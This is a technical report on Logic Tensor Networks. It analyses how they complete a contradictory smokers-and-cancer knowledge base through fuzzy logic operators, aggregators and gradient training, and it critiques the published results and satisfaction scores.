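# Logical Rules and Learned Representations in Neuro-Symbolic AI: Completing Knowledge Bases That Contradict Themselves

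## Knowledge bases, learned vectors and a small example that contradicts itself

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which draw conclusions from statements that people have written down. Part of the field deals with knowledge bases, which contain general rules and facts about named objects. Knowledge bases nearly always have gaps. One may record that a person smokes, for instance, but not whether that person has cancer. A neuro-symbolic system learns a numerical representation of each object, adjusts those representations until they agree as well as possible with the facts and rules, and then uses them to fill the gaps. However, the facts and rules often contradict each other, and classical logic cannot draw useful conclusions from contradictory statements.

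### Facts, rules and models

The example has two people, Alice (a) and Bob (b). A predicate is a property or relation with empty places for names, such as S(x) for "x smokes" or F(x,y) for "x is a friend of y". Filling the places with names gives a fact, such as S(a), "Alice smokes". The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬S(b) is the fact that Bob does not smoke. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) uses the same two people to contrast facts with rules. The facts are that Alice smokes and that Alice and Bob are friends, and the rule is that smokers influence their friends to smoke.

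That last statement is a rule, because it covers everybody. Logicians write "for all x" as ∀x and "there exists a y" as ∃y. Their order matters, because ∀x∃y F(x,y) means that everyone has at least one friend, while ∃y∀x F(x,y) means that one particular person is everyone's friend. Most rules also contain an arrow, read "if … then", which is weaker than "causes". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "If Bob smokes, Bob has cancer" is therefore true whenever Bob does not smoke, whether or not he has cancer. Applying a rule to particular people gives an instance of it, and a rule is true when all its instances are.

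The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines an interpretation as a collection of objects and, for each predicate, a choice of which objects it is true of. An interpretation that makes every statement in a set true is a model of the set, and a set with at least one model is satisfiable. Consistency is the corresponding idea for proofs. A set is consistent if one cannot deduce both a statement and its negation from it. In classical logic, a set is consistent exactly when it is satisfiable. The statements about Alice and Bob have a model in which both of them smoke, but adding the fact that Bob does not smoke leaves no model.

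One might hope that a contradiction about Bob would do harm only to conclusions about Bob. It does not stay there, as three lines show:

1. Bob smokes. So "Bob smokes or Paris is in Peru" is true, since an "or" needs only one true half.
2. Bob does not smoke. So the first half of that "or" is false.
3. The second half must then be the true one: Paris is in Peru.

The same argument works for any other statement in place of the one about Paris, including its negation. Logicians call this explosion. The entry *Paraconsistent Logics* traces the argument to the twelfth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits it to William of Soissons. A program that answers questions by classical deduction from a contradictory knowledge base can therefore justify "yes" to every question and to its opposite. The Stanford entry also notes that computers often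 hold inconsistent information, because operators make mistakes or the data come from several sources, and that no clean-up method can guarantee consistency in general.

### Vectors and missing facts

An embedding is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that represents an object or a relation. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) represented each person in their smoking example with five numbers, initially random. Each predicate has a small neural network that outputs a value between 0 and 1. The networks for "smokes" and "has cancer" take one person's vector as input, and the network for "is a friend of" takes two. Training adjusts the vectors and the networks together. Nobody decides in advance what any of the five numbers means. People whose vectors end up close together tend to get similar predictions, so a regularity in the data can affect a prediction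 even if nobody has written it down as a rule.

Knowledge completion means assigning truth values to the statements that a knowledge base leaves open. Deduction can settle some of them. If Alice smokes, Bob is her friend and smoking spreads between friends, then Bob smokes, and this conclusion is as reliable as the statements it follows from. When deduction can't settle a statement, a system with embeddings guesses from similarity. The guess may be good, but the premises don't guarantee it.

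Whether a knowledge base has gaps depends on how we interpret missing statements. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing statement is false. People read train timetables this way, assuming that no train runs at 14:10 if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown. People often combine the closed-world assumption with a second one, that the named objects are the only ones that exist. "Everyone has a friend" then means that everyone has a friend among the named objects. Without this second assumption, Bob's friend may be someone the knowledge base doesn't name, and, as *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* points out, an infinite domain has infinitely many candidates and no certainty about any one of them.

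Badreddine and colleagues give the usual reasons for combining rules with learned vectors. Networks that learn from data alone need a lot of it, do poorly on cases unlike those they trained on, and are hard to understand. Purely symbolic programs handle incomplete or inaccurate data badly and are often too slow for real problems. One of their experiments shows how much a rule can help. The task was to add pairs of two-digit numbers from images of handwritten digits, and the training examples were labelled only with the sums, not the digits. An ordinary network trained to predict the sum directly got 47% of the test sums right after 15,000 examples and 2% after 1,500. A Logic Tensor Network (LTN), a system that trains its representations to satisfy as much of a knowledge base as possible, was given a rule stating how digits make up a sum, and it scored 95% and 88%. These are averages over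 the best ten of fifteen runs for each system, because the LTN got stuck at the start of training in about one run in five.

The gap is large, but addition is about the easiest case for a rule, because it has no exceptions and so the data never contradict it. "Smokers' friends smoke" is harder to use because some smokers have friends who don't smoke.

### Fourteen people

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) first described the system in *Logic Tensor Networks* and tried it on a knowledge base small enough to check by hand. They adapted the knowledge base from an example in the literature on Markov logic, which attaches weights to rules. Fourteen people, a to n, form two groups, and a third predicate, C(x), means "x has cancer".

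| | First group (a to h) | Second group (i to n) |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | a, e, f, g | i, n |
| Non-smokers | b, c, d, h | j, k, l, m |
| Have cancer | a, e | unknown |
| Do not have cancer | b, c, d, f, g, h | unknown |
| Friendships | ab, ae, af, ag, bc, cd, ef, gh | ij, im, kl, mn |

The other twenty pairs in the first group are not friends, and the knowledge base contains those negative facts too. It has no facts about friendship between the groups. Five rules complete it:

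1. Nobody is their own friend: ∀x ¬F(x,x).
2. Friendship is symmetric: ∀x∀y (F(x,y) → F(y,x)).
3. Everyone has a friend: ∀x∃y F(x,y).
4. Smoking spreads between friends: ∀x∀y (S(x) ∧ F(x,y) → S(y)), where ∧ means "and".
5. Smoking causes cancer, or rather, whoever smokes has cancer: ∀x (S(x) → C(x)).

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez adopt the open-world assumption, without which the example would make little sense. They entered each friendship in one direction only, F(a,b) but not F(b,a). If every missing statement were false, all twelve friendships would break the symmetry rule, six of the fourteen people would have no friends, and the smokers i and n would not have cancer, which would violate rule 5. Under the open-world assumption, the missing statements are unknown, and the rules help to fill them in. For example, F(b,a) follows from symmetry and C(i) from rule 5. But no chain of sensible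 steps from the facts and rules shows whether k has cancer, because neither k nor k's only recorded friend smokes.

The published versions of the example differ slightly. The 2016 listing includes g among both the smokers and the non-smokers. The second entry is almost certainly a slip, because the paper states elsewhere that f and g smoke and do not have cancer, and it reports a satisfaction of about 1 for the facts without the rules, which would be impossible with g on both lists. Badreddine and colleagues list g only as a smoker, but they change the second group so that j smokes instead of i, and m's friend is j instead of i. They also add a sixth rule, that whoever does not have cancer does not smoke, which in classical logic is equivalent to rule 5. The project's own code, *smokes friends cancer.ipynb*, has a different sixth rule, that whoever does not smoke does not have cancer. This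 rule is not redundant, since it would settle the question about k. From here on, this report uses the 2016 version, with g only as a smoker and the five rules above.

Other researchers have changed the example further. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) keeps the first group and the five rules and adds three more. *ULLER* (2024), a proposal for a common language for neuro-symbolic systems, has a version in which friends of friends are friends and friendless people smoke. The first of those rules would contradict the 2016 facts, because a is a friend of b and b is a friend of c, but a and c are not friends.

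### How the contradiction arises

The facts alone have a model, and so do the rules alone, since two friends who do not smoke satisfy all five. Together, the facts and rules give the following.

1. a smokes. (Fact)
2. a is a friend of b. (Fact)
3. If a smokes and a is a friend of b, then b smokes. (Instance of rule 4)
4. b smokes. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. b does not smoke. (Fact)

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez conclude from this clash that the facts must have different and unknown degrees of truth.

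The deduction can continue past b. If b smokes, then so does c, and if c smokes, then so does d. Likewise, h smokes because g does. All eight people in the first group therefore smoke, and by rule 5 all eight have cancer. These conclusions contradict ten recorded facts, four about who does not smoke and six about who does not have cancer.

Ten contradicted facts do not mean ten broken rule instances, however. Suppose one leaves every recorded fact as it stands, fills in the reverse friendships by symmetry, and checks the instances of the rules in the first group one at a time. "If b smokes and b is a friend of c, then c smokes" passes, because according to the facts b does not smoke. Only four instances fail:

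| Rule | Failed instance | Facts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking spreads | from a to b | a smokes, a is a friend of b, b does not smoke |
| Smoking spreads | from g to h | g smokes, g is a friend of h, h does not smoke |
| Smoking causes cancer | for f | f smokes, f does not have cancer |
| Smoking causes cancer | for g | g smokes, g does not have cancer |

These four are the direct conflicts that a system has to resolve in the first group, by giving up some of a fact, some of a rule, or a little of each. They come from two separate sources. In discussing their results, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez attribute the inconsistency to the cancer rule, because of f and g. But deleting that rule would leave the conflict about b, whose derivation never uses it, and deleting the rule about spreading instead would still leave f smoking without having cancer.

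The second group also has conflicts, all with rule 4. The smoker i has two friends, j and m, who do not smoke, and because friendship is symmetric, m is also a friend of the smoker n. Only k and l, two friends who do not smoke, appear in no failed instance. Explosion still affects them, because in classical logic "b smokes" and "b does not smoke" together imply both that k has cancer and that k does not.

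## How formulas receive degrees of truth from vectors

In classical logic, "b smokes" must be either true or false, and either value contradicts part of the knowledge base. LTN also allows values in between, so training can search for a compromise. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez named its language Real Logic because names stand for vectors of real numbers and predicates for functions of those vectors. Formulas follow the grammar of ordinary logic, but the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if" are arithmetic operations, and "for all" and "there exists" are kinds of average. A grounding specifies the vectors and functions, which determine every formula's degree of truth. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez describe this number as confidence in the formula, which leaves open whether it is a probability.

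### Names and predicates

In *logLTN*, Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) give a toy grounding for friendship. Suppose a's vector is (3, 2, 0, 5), b's is (1, 0, 0, 4), and "is a friend of" measures the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 23, and the product of the two lengths is about 25.4, so "a is a friend of b" has the value 23/25.4, or about 0.905. This function automatically obeys the symmetry rule, but it also gives everyone a friendship value of 1 with themselves, which breaks rule 1 as badly as possible, so a useful predicate needs adjustable parameters.

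The 2016 version of LTN grounds each predicate P in a neural tensor network, a design from earlier work on completing knowledge bases:

G(P)(v) = σ( uᵀ tanh( vᵀWv + Vv + B ) )

- v is the input. For "is a friend of", the two people's vectors are joined end to end.
- W is a stack of k square tables of weights. Each table multiplies every pair of entries in v by a weight and adds up the results, so it can respond to combinations, such as a high third number for x together with a low seventh number for y.
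- Vv + B is k ordinary weighted sums of the entries, each with a constant added.
- tanh squeezes each of the k totals into the range from −1 to 1, and u weights them and adds them up to a single number.
- σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5 and 2 into 0.88.

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez allowed up to thirty numbers per person and set k to 10. At full size, the friendship network has 36,620 adjustable numbers and the whole system has more than 55,000, for a knowledge base of about sixty facts. A system this flexible can fit almost any consistent set of facts, so a good fit is by itself weak evidence that it has learned anything. Badreddine and colleagues later let users ground a predicate in any network. For the smokers example, they used small networks with two hidden layers of eight units, for a total of about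 500 adjustable numbers, including the people's vectors.

In many applications the vectors are data, such as the pixels of an image, and training adjusts only the predicates. The fourteen people have no such data, so training has to find their vectors too.

### And, or, not and if

The negation of a statement with value x has the value 1 − x. If "b smokes" has the value 0.7, "b does not smoke" has the value 0.3, and raising one value lowers the other by the same amount.

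There are more options for "and". In fuzzy logic, the study of logics with degrees of truth, any function that meets four conditions can serve as "and" and is called a t-norm. The order of the inputs must not matter, nor the grouping when there are three or more. Raising an input must never lower the result, and combining a value with 1 must leave that value unchanged. Most of the literature uses the Gödel, product or Łukasiewicz t-norm. Each has a matching "or", since "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not-a and not-b)".

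There are two common ways to define "if" using "and", "or" and "not". An S-implication defines "if a then c" as "not a, or c". An R-implication defines its truth value as the largest z for which "a and z" is no truer than c.

| | a and b | a or b | S-implication | R-implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c), called Kleene-Dienes | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
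| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ac, called Reichenbach | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a, called Goguen |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | a + b, or 1 if that is larger than 1 | 1 − a + c, or 1 if that is larger than 1 | the same |

Every entry agrees with classical logic when the inputs are 0 or 1. In between they come apart. Take the instance "if f smokes, f has cancer", with "f smokes" at 0.8 and "f has cancer" at 0.3:

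- Łukasiewicz: 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5
- Reichenbach: 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44
- Kleene-Dienes: the larger of 0.2 and 0.3, which is 0.3

The Goguen implication gives 0.375, and the Gödel R-implication again gives 0.3. The rule's degree of truth therefore means little unless one knows which operators were used to compute it.

The value of a contradiction also depends on the system. With "b smokes" at 0.5, the statement "b smokes and b does not smoke" has the value 0 under Łukasiewicz, 0.25 under product and 0.5 under Gödel. Badreddine and colleagues list which classical laws hold in each system. Of the three, only Łukasiewicz always makes "p and not p" completely false and "p or not p" completely true, while only Gödel always gives "a and (b or c)" the same value as "(a and b) or (a and c)". Under fuzzy operators, two classically equivalent ways of writing a rule can therefore receive different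 values.

### From instances to rules

A rule that begins "for all x" has one instance per person, and an aggregator turns their values into one. Suppose four instances have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 0.875. Their harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 4/5 = 0.8. Badreddine and colleagues use a generalised mean of the error, meaning the distance of each value from 1:

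1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

The errors are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. With p = 2, the mean of their squares is 0.0625, the square root of that is 0.25, and the result is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With p = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p grows, it approaches the minimum, which is 0.5 here, and at p = 6 it is 0.60.

The differences are larger for a rule with real exceptions. If we take the recorded facts about the first group at face value, the cancer rule holds for six people and fails for f and g.

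| Aggregator | Values 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | Cancer rule, first group |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean of the error, p = 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 |

Four of the six successes are people who don't smoke, for whom the rule holds whatever their health. LTN can leave them out with a guarded quantifier, which averages only over objects that meet a condition. Counting only the four smokers lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.75 to 0.5. However, the condition must be either true or false for each object, and training cannot adjust it.

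The translation of "there exists" has changed between versions. In 2016, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez translated "everyone has a friend" as "x is a friend of f(x)", where f is a trainable function that turns x's vector into the vector of a typical friend, who need not be one of the fourteen people. Badreddine and colleagues instead take a generalised mean of the values for the people listed, with p chosen so that the highest values count most. This requires everyone to have a friend among the fourteen.

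### What training maximises

In the 2016 definitions, each formula comes with a truth interval [v, w] between 0 and 1, and a grounding satisfies the formula if it gives the formula a degree of truth in that interval. Otherwise, the satisfiability error is the distance from the degree of truth to the nearest end of the interval. If "b smokes" has a degree of truth of 0.5, the error is 0.2 for the interval [0.7, 1] and 0.5 for the interval [1, 1]. Wide intervals can make a classical contradiction satisfiable. If "b smokes" and "b does not smoke" both have the interval [0.5, 1], a value of 0.5 satisfies both.

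When no grounding satisfies everything, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez look for the best one available. They define the best satisfiability problem as finding the grounding, within a chosen family such as all tensor networks of a certain size, that has the smallest total error on a finite set of instances of the formulas. In the smokers example, they set the degree of truth of every recorded fact to 1, although the method also allows intervals.

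Badreddine and colleagues dropped the intervals and stated the aim as a single maximum:

θ* = argmax over θ of SatAgg( G_θ(φ) for all φ in K )

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, K is the knowledge base, and SatAgg is another aggregator, usually the one used for "for all". Averaging happens twice, first over the instances of each rule and then over the formulas. A rule about pairs has 196 instances among fourteen people, but it contributes only one number to the second average.

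How the system settles a conflict depends on which average it uses. Consider f alone, with three formulas: f smokes, f does not have cancer, and if f smokes then f has cancer. Suppose the two truth values can move freely and the implication is Reichenbach's.

- The arithmetic mean can reach 2/3 and no more. Giving up any one of the three formulas completely achieves this, and so do many mixtures, so the mean gives no reason to prefer one to another.
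- The mean of the error with p = 2 has a single best point, with "f smokes" at 0.68, "f has cancer" at 0.32 and the rule at 0.53.
- The minimum is highest when all three formulas stand at 0.62.

With the Łukasiewicz operators and the harmonic mean, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez used, all three formulas end at a truth value of two-thirds. So averaging alone can give the facts about f intermediate degrees of truth, without any evidence that those facts are doubtful. In a real LTN the values cannot move so freely, because f's vector also determines f's friendships, and every person shares the same three networks.

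### Raising the conclusion or lowering the premise

Training uses gradients. The gradient of a formula with respect to a truth value is how fast the formula's value rises as that truth value rises. The software multiplies gradients backwards through the networks to find how each weight and each vector entry should change, then adjusts them slightly in that direction.

An implication becomes truer if its conclusion rises, but also if its premise falls. For Reichenbach's 1 − a + ac, the slope for the conclusion is a, and the slope for the premise is −(1 − c). With f at 0.8 for smoking and 0.3 for cancer, the operators give these slopes:

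| Implication | Slope for "f has cancer" | Slope for "f smokes" |
|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | −1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1.25 | −0.47 |
| Gödel R-implication | 1 | 0 |

Changing each truth value by a tenth of its Reichenbach slope raises cancer to 0.38 and lowers smoking to 0.73, which raises the implication from 0.44 to 0.55. About half of that increase comes from lowering the truth value of "f smokes". With the Kleene-Dienes implication, a step changes only one of the two values. If "f smokes" had started at 0.6, the step would have lowered the premise and left the conclusion unchanged.

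Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger work through the same calculation for symmetry. If the recorded fact "a is a friend of b" has truth 0.9 and the unrecorded "b is a friend of a" has truth 0.2, the slope is −0.8 for the recorded direction and 0.9 for the unrecorded one. Training on the rule alone would therefore lower the truth of the recorded friendship almost as fast as it raised that of the missing one. Because the recorded friendship is also in the knowledge base as a fact, the gradient from that fact counteracts the decrease, but a premise that no fact supports has no such gradient.

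van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, discuss which repair is right, using the rule that all ravens are black. Suppose a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black. Perhaps it is a black raven after all, or perhaps it isn't a raven. The network may also be wrong on both counts, or the object may be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. Since the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than it contains ravens, lowering the premise is usually the better bet. But an operator that does a little of both can go astray. Starting from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", gradient steps on the Reichenbach implication could end at 0.3 and 1. The network would then be certain that the object is black because it had once seemed to be a raven, and would no longer believe that it is one.

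### Gradients that vanish or explode

Some operators that are reasonable as logic work poorly for training. The Łukasiewicz "and" of 0.4 and 0.4 is 0, and it stays 0 if one input rises to 0.5, so the slope is zero and gives training no signal. This happens for half of all randomly drawn pairs of inputs. van Krieken and colleagues prove that a Łukasiewicz aggregator of n values has a nonzero gradient for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, which for fourteen values is about one in 87 billion.

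The minimum's gradient never vanishes, but it reaches only the lowest input. If a rule has exceptions, its lowest instance is likely to be one of them. Training on the cancer rule would therefore concentrate on whichever of f and g currently satisfied the rule less, and the other people would contribute nothing.

Multiplication has gentler slopes, but they can be too small when the conjunction most needs correcting. The slope of ab with respect to a is b, so if a and b are both near 0, both are hardly corrected. Long products also shrink quickly. If all 196 instances of a rule about pairs have the value 0.9, their product is about one in a billion. The usual remedy is to add the logarithms of the values instead of multiplying them.

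Badreddine and colleagues chose the product "and" and "or", the Reichenbach implication and generalised means, which have trouble only at the edges of the range. The slopes of "and" vanish when both inputs are exactly 0, for example, and the gradient formula for the mean of the error contains a factor that grows without limit as every instance approaches 1. Their "stable product" operators avoid the edges by shifting the inputs slightly, using a tiny positive number ε:

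- π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε keeps a value away from 0.
- π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a keeps a value away from 1.

The stable "and" is π₀(a) × π₀(b), the stable implication applies π₀ to the premise and π₁ to the conclusion, and the mean of the error applies π₁ to every value. A small logical drawback is that combining a with 1 no longer gives exactly a, so the stable "and" is not a t-norm. The change prevents numerical failures, but it leaves the slopes near the edge very small and does not resolve the choice between premise and conclusion.

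### Which operators work in practice

van Krieken and colleagues tested operators on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the images. Rules had to supply the rest, and one kind of rule has exactly the form of "smoking spreads between friends": if x is a zero, and x and y are the same digit, then y is a zero. A network trained on the labels alone recognised 95.2% of the test digits. Holding the other operators fixed and varying the implication gave:

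| Implication | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% |
| Goguen | 93.6% |
| Gödel R-implication | 90.5% |

The comparison between the Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications is the most informative, because they have the same slope for the conclusion and differ only in that the Gödel implication never lowers the premise. The rules did more harm than good when they could not lower the premise. With the Reichenbach implication, 91% of the total gradient went into lowering premises, and 98% of that gradient was correct.

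That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two images picked at random are rarely both zeros, so lowering the degree of truth of such a premise is nearly always right, and the researchers treat 99% as the threshold for clearly beating chance. In the smokers example, by contrast, six of the fourteen people smoke and the knowledge base records who they are, so there is no reason to expect that lowering a premise's degree of truth will usually be correct.

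The choice of aggregator mattered more than the choice of implication. Adding logarithms gave 96.3% and the mean of the error with p = 2 gave 96.2%, but the minimum gave 86.6% and Łukasiewicz 78.2%. If all the operators must come from one family, van Krieken and colleagues recommend product with Reichenbach. They got their best result, 98.0%, with a mixture of families that no longer satisfies the usual logical laws. The mixture included an S-shaped version of Reichenbach, which weakens the gradient for instances that are already nearly true. But a method built specifically for learning from few labels had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) keeps these recommendations and adds that the field still needs a proper comparison of ways to introduce background knowledge.

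The stable product operators also had problems. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger tested them on a task in which a network had to name objects in photographs and identify which were parts of others. The network was given labels for 5% of the training data, along with 57 rules, such as that any part of a bottle is a cap or a body. With p = 2, it named only 1.9% of the objects correctly, yet broke the fewest rules of any system tested. It had put nearly everything into loosely constrained types such as "background" and classified no object as part of another, so the premises of the rules were false. The three formulas for the labelled examples were too few to affect the average. With p = 6, accuracy rose to 34.5%, but on the digit-addition task with 1,500 examples, the same setting averaged only 30.5%, against 62.8% for p = 2, and results varied widely between runs.

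Their alternative, logLTN, works with logarithms throughout. "And" becomes addition, and "for all" becomes the mean of the logarithms, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the original values (0.84 for 1, 1, 1 and 0.5). Using a mean instead of a sum keeps a rule with 801 instances from outweighing a rule with five. logLTN labeled 55.5% of the objects correctly and scored 88.3% on the addition task with little variation, avoiding the failed starts that LTN had on that task. But it broke about nine times as many part-whole rules as the network that labeled everything background. High rule satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of good predictions unless one also checks how the system achieved it.

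Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one set of operators, though product remains a common default. *Differentiable Fuzzy Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (2025) adopts it because it is smooth, and *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) uses it to combine quantifiers such as "most of" in a reasoning component for language models. Because products tend to sink towards zero, *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) suggests t-norms that give higher values, and *ANDRE* (2026), a system that learns rules from examples, uses a smooth approximation of the minimum instead. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) relies on a matrix method that amounts to the Łukasiewicz "and" over the conditions of a rule. With only a few conditions, the gradient vanishes far less often than it does over hundreds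 of instances. These arguments mostly concern the shape of the functions, and a shape that works well for learning consistent rules may not work well for dividing up a contradiction.

Recent work often treats LTN as one setting of a more general framework. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets a user keep the same formulas and neural networks while switching between classical, fuzzy and probabilistic logic. An LTN corresponds to choosing fuzzy logic with neural networks for the predicates. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) gives a more exact distinction, in which LTN assigns all belief to a single fuzzy interpretation, whereas probabilistic systems such as NeuPSL spread probability over many. The value that a trained LTN gives to "k has cancer" therefore comes from one grounding, and another training run may produce a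 different grounding that satisfies the knowledge base equally well.

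## What the network learned from the contradictory knowledge base

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez trained their 2016 system on the fourteen people twice, first with the facts alone and then with the facts and the five rules. The system had to find the degree of truth of each recorded fact, a value for each missing one, and a vector for each person. In both experiments, they used the tensor networks, Łukasiewicz operators and harmonic mean described above, and treated every recorded fact as fully true. They trained the system for 5,000 steps with RMSProp, a gradient method that scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

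The paper reports the resulting value of every statement about smoking and cancer, and of every friendship within each group, which is enough to recompute most of its conclusions. But it reports only one set of values per experiment, so readers can't tell how much the values would have changed with another random start.

### Facts without rules

When trained on the facts alone, the network matched every recorded fact to two decimal places. This is unsurprising, given that the network is so flexible and the facts are consistent.

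Serafini and d'Avila Garcez point to three predictions about missing facts that no deduction from the known facts would give: c is a friend of b (0.82), g is a friend of b (1.00), and b is not a friend of a (the friendship has the value 0.00). They explain the first two by the vectors of c and g, which happened to point in similar directions, so facts about either one's friendships affected the predictions about the other's.

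This experiment did not include the symmetry rule, but the rule can be used to check the guesses, and only the first is right. The knowledge base records that a is a friend of b and that b is not a friend of g, so the other two guesses would each make a friendship one-sided. The network also gave all six people in the second group a value of 0.03 or less for cancer, including the smokers i and n.

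### Adding the five rules

The second experiment changed many of the missing values.

| Statement | Facts only | Facts and rules |
|---|---|---|
| i has cancer | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| n has cancer | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| k has cancer | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| m is a friend of i | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| j is a friend of i | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| b is a friend of a | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| l is a friend of k | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez report that, with the rules, the network predicts cancer for i and n and infers from symmetry that m is a friend of i. The first claim holds up. The second is a poor example of inference from the rules, because the network already gave that friendship a value of 1.00 before it had any rules.

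Symmetry did help elsewhere. The knowledge base records twelve friendships and thirty non-friendships in one direction each, and the symmetry rule settles the other direction of all forty-two. Counting a value above 0.5 as "friends" gives the following numbers of correct answers:

| | Friendships (12) | Non-friendships (30) | All (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Facts and rules | 7 | 30 | 37 |
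| Always answering "not friends" | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Without rules, the network did worse than it would have by always answering "not friends". It did clearly better with the rules, but five of the twelve friendships were still one-sided, including the one between a and b.

The value of 0.34 for "k has cancer" is harder to interpret, because no rule pushes it that high. Since "k smokes" has the value 0.14, the instance "if k smokes, k has cancer" is completely true whenever "k has cancer" is at least 0.14. The 0.34 must therefore come from k's vector and the network for cancer that everybody shares, and there is no reason to expect the same number from a second run.

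The degrees of truth of the recorded facts also changed. Those for smoking and cancer fell from 1.00 to between 0.81 and 0.87, while those for the twelve recorded friendships stayed at 0.91 or higher. The facts involved in a contradiction fell only slightly further than the others, so a reader who saw only the degrees of truth would have trouble picking them out. Both facts about f, who smokes without having cancer, ended at 0.81, while the corresponding facts about e, who appears in no failed instance, ended at 0.84 and 0.85. Even the facts that k and l don't smoke fell to 0.86 and 0.84, though no rule connects either person to a conflict. The most likely reason is that the networks are shared, so a change that eases one person's conflict also shifts everyone else's values.

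### Who bears the cost of a contradiction

Let s be the value of "f smokes" and c the value of "f has cancer", with s at least as large as c. Under the Łukasiewicz implication, the three conflicting formulas have the values s, 1 − c and 1 − s + c, which always add up to 2. They would add up to 3 if all three were fully true, so training can only change how the shortfall of 1 is divided among them.

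For f the three values are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.38. The two facts lost 0.19 each and the instance of the rule lost 0.62. The conflict about b involves four formulas, whose values add up to 3:

- a smokes: 0.84
- a is a friend of b: 0.95
- b does not smoke: 0.87
- if a smokes and a is a friend of b, then b smokes: 0.34

Here too, the instance of the rule accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. If the three formulas about f had equal weight and their truth values could vary freely, each would have ended with a truth value of two-thirds. But each fact is a formula of its own, while the instance about f is one of many inside the cancer rule, so making that instance mostly false lowers the overall score less than making a fact false would.

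### Why one rule scored 77% and another 96%

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez report these scores for the rules after training:

| Rule | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Nobody is their own friend | 0.98 |
| Friendship is symmetric | 0.90 in each group |
| Everyone has a friend | 1.0 |
| Smoking spreads between friends | 0.96 in the first group, 0.92 in the second |
| Smoking causes cancer | 0.77 |

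They blame the cancer rule for the inconsistency, but the spreading rule contradicts the facts too, and its score hides this.

What follows is a reconstruction from the published truth values, not a calculation that the paper contains. In the first group, each of the two rules has exactly two instances below 1. For the cancer rule they are f's, at 0.38, and g's, at 0.37. For the spreading rule they are the one from a to b, at 0.34, and the one from g to h, at 0.38. If anything, the network broke the spreading rule slightly worse. But the cancer rule has one instance per person and the spreading rule one per pair, so the harmonic means are far apart:

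- Cancer: 8 / (6 + 1/0.38 + 1/0.37) = 0.71
- Spreading: 64 / (62 + 1/0.34 + 1/0.38) = 0.95

The reconstruction does not reproduce the reported scores exactly. The cancer rule scores 0.71 over the eight people of the first group and 0.81 over all fourteen, compared with the reported 0.77, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. Two broken instances at 0.46 would give both 0.77 over eight people and 0.96 over sixty-four pairs, but the published values are lower than 0.46. The paper doesn't say which instances each score covers. These discrepancies don't affect the explanation, because two similar pairs of violations produce very different scores with any of these figures.

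Most of the sixty-two instances that dilute the violations are true for a trivial reason. "If b smokes and b is a friend of h, then h smokes" holds because b doesn't smoke and isn't h's friend. In only seven of the sixty-four does the premise have a value above 0.5, and those are the only ones that put the rule to the test. Leaving out the rest changes the picture:

| Rule | All instances | Only instances whose premise holds |
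|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer, all fourteen people | 0.81 | 0.64 (6 instances) |
| Smoking spreads, first group | 0.95 | 0.66 (7 instances) |
| Smoking spreads, second group | 0.90 | 0.44 (3 instances) |

In the second group, the extreme case, the smokers have three friendships with non-smokers and none with each other. The network therefore broke the rule every time it applied, but the rule still scored 0.90.

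The effect grows with the population. If ninety-two non-smokers with no friends joined the first group and the broken instances kept their values, the cancer rule's score would rise to 0.97 and the spreading rule's to 0.9996, although nothing would have changed for the people the rules concern.

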